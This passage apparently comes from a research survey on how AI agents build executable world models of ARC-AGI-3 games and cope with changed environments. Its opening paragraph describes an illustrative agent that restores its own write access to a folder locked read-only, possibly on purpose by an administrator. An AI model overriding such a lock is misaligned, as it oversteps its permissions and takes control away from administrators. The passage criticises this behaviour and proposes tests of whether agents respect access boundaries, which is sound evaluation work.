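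Success on a changed task can also be the wrong outcome. In one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations, a folder has become read-only and the agent adapts by restoring its own write access. If an administrator had locked the folder on purpose, a less adaptable agent that stopped and reported the problem would have behaved better. The same is true of D1, which somebody may have locked to keep the robot out. Grading only task completion does not distinguish removing an accidental obstacle from overriding a prohibition. Singh and colleagues suggest that future tests could check whether agents respect access boundaries.

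### Models that agents write as code

In ARC-AGI-3, several agents write a program that describes the game and use it to plan. *Twin* (2026) presents one that works as follows:

1. A coding agent plays and records what each action does.
2. It writes a Python program of the game's rules, and revises the program until its predictions match every recorded transition.
3. It writes several rival guesses at the goal, because the game does not reveal what counts as winning.
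4. It searches inside the program for efficient plans that would satisfy these guesses, then tries one in the real game.

*Twin* describes recovering a game's rules as tractable. Working out the goal is harder because an agent that has never won has no example of winning.

Being able to run code already makes a large difference. *Twin* reports that a strong model scored 7.8% when it played directly and 61.1% in an off-the-shelf coding harness. *Schema* (2026) tests what an explicit model of the game adds. Its agent writes a program of the game and certifies it. With either Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's Sol, this agent cleared all 25 public games. The same two models cleared 14 and 15 in ordinary coding harnesses, where they could also run code and keep notes. On one level, the agent with a program needed 279 actions, while an agent that described the rules in prose needed 1,219. If a person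 also needed 279, the first agent would score 100% for the level and the second about 5%.

Results on the public games are weak evidence of generality, because developers can study those games while designing their agents. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) says that its agent was developed mostly on a single public game, and that only private games can directly test how well the approach generalises. SAIL-ON addressed this problem with a firewall between designers and evaluators. GPT-6 Astra's results are more informative because they come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize observed that Astra represented the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state, so the strongest language models may now build models of a game's rules without a special harness.

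A program of this kind is a learned model, like the rules of WorldCloner, because the agent derived it from its observations, with help from what it had learned about games and code in pretraining. It still has the form of an engineered model and some of the advantages of that form. People can read it, a planner can search it, and the agent can correct one rule without disturbing the rest. HYDRA could revise only the quantities on a list, but an agent that writes its own code can add a variable for "locked" when it needs one, provided that its sensors let it observe the effects of a lock.

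Some weaknesses remain. Suppose the fetching robot writes a program after going through D1 a hundred times. The rules "going through D1 leads to R2" and "going through D1 leads to R2 unless D1 is locked" both match every transition, so the robot cannot tell from its record which is correct. If it prefers the shorter rule, its program makes the same closed-world assumption as STRIPS and predicts with complete confidence that the door will open, even when it is locked.

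When somebody locks D1, the agent detects the change immediately because its first failed attempt to open D1 contradicts the program. Diagnosing the change is harder, because D1 may be shut for good, may need a key, or may open only a hundred times, and each of these rules matches all 101 observations. The agent has to choose an experiment that distinguishes them. Pretraining helps by making a key a far more natural guess than a limit of a hundred openings, but the same preference is a handicap if the environment is unusual.

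Requiring a match with every transition also depends on the environment being deterministic, which *Twin* assumes. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, an exact program would need a special rule for each slip. HYDRA's threshold allows for such noise, but it misses small changes.

*Algebraic World Model* shows how a learned program can support proofs. Its agent learned rules for the 25 public games, with a median of six object types and ten rules per game. It wrote the rules in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, and used such models to prove that certain things are impossible in a game. As with a safety proof, the conclusion holds for the real game only if the rules allow everything the game allows.

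This coverage premise now depends on learning. *Algebraic World Model* tested it by freezing the learned rules and checking them against new sequences of play, and the rules accepted every valid transition. This is better evidence than a match with the observations used to learn the rules, but it covers only the situations that came up in the new play. A proof based on a learned program therefore gives certainty about the program, but the evidence that the program fits the environment is experimental.

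These games are also small enough for one program to model completely. A terminal agent cannot model a whole operating system this way, so it would have to choose which parts to include. In the server task, it would probably assume that nohup works, so its program would not cover the change.
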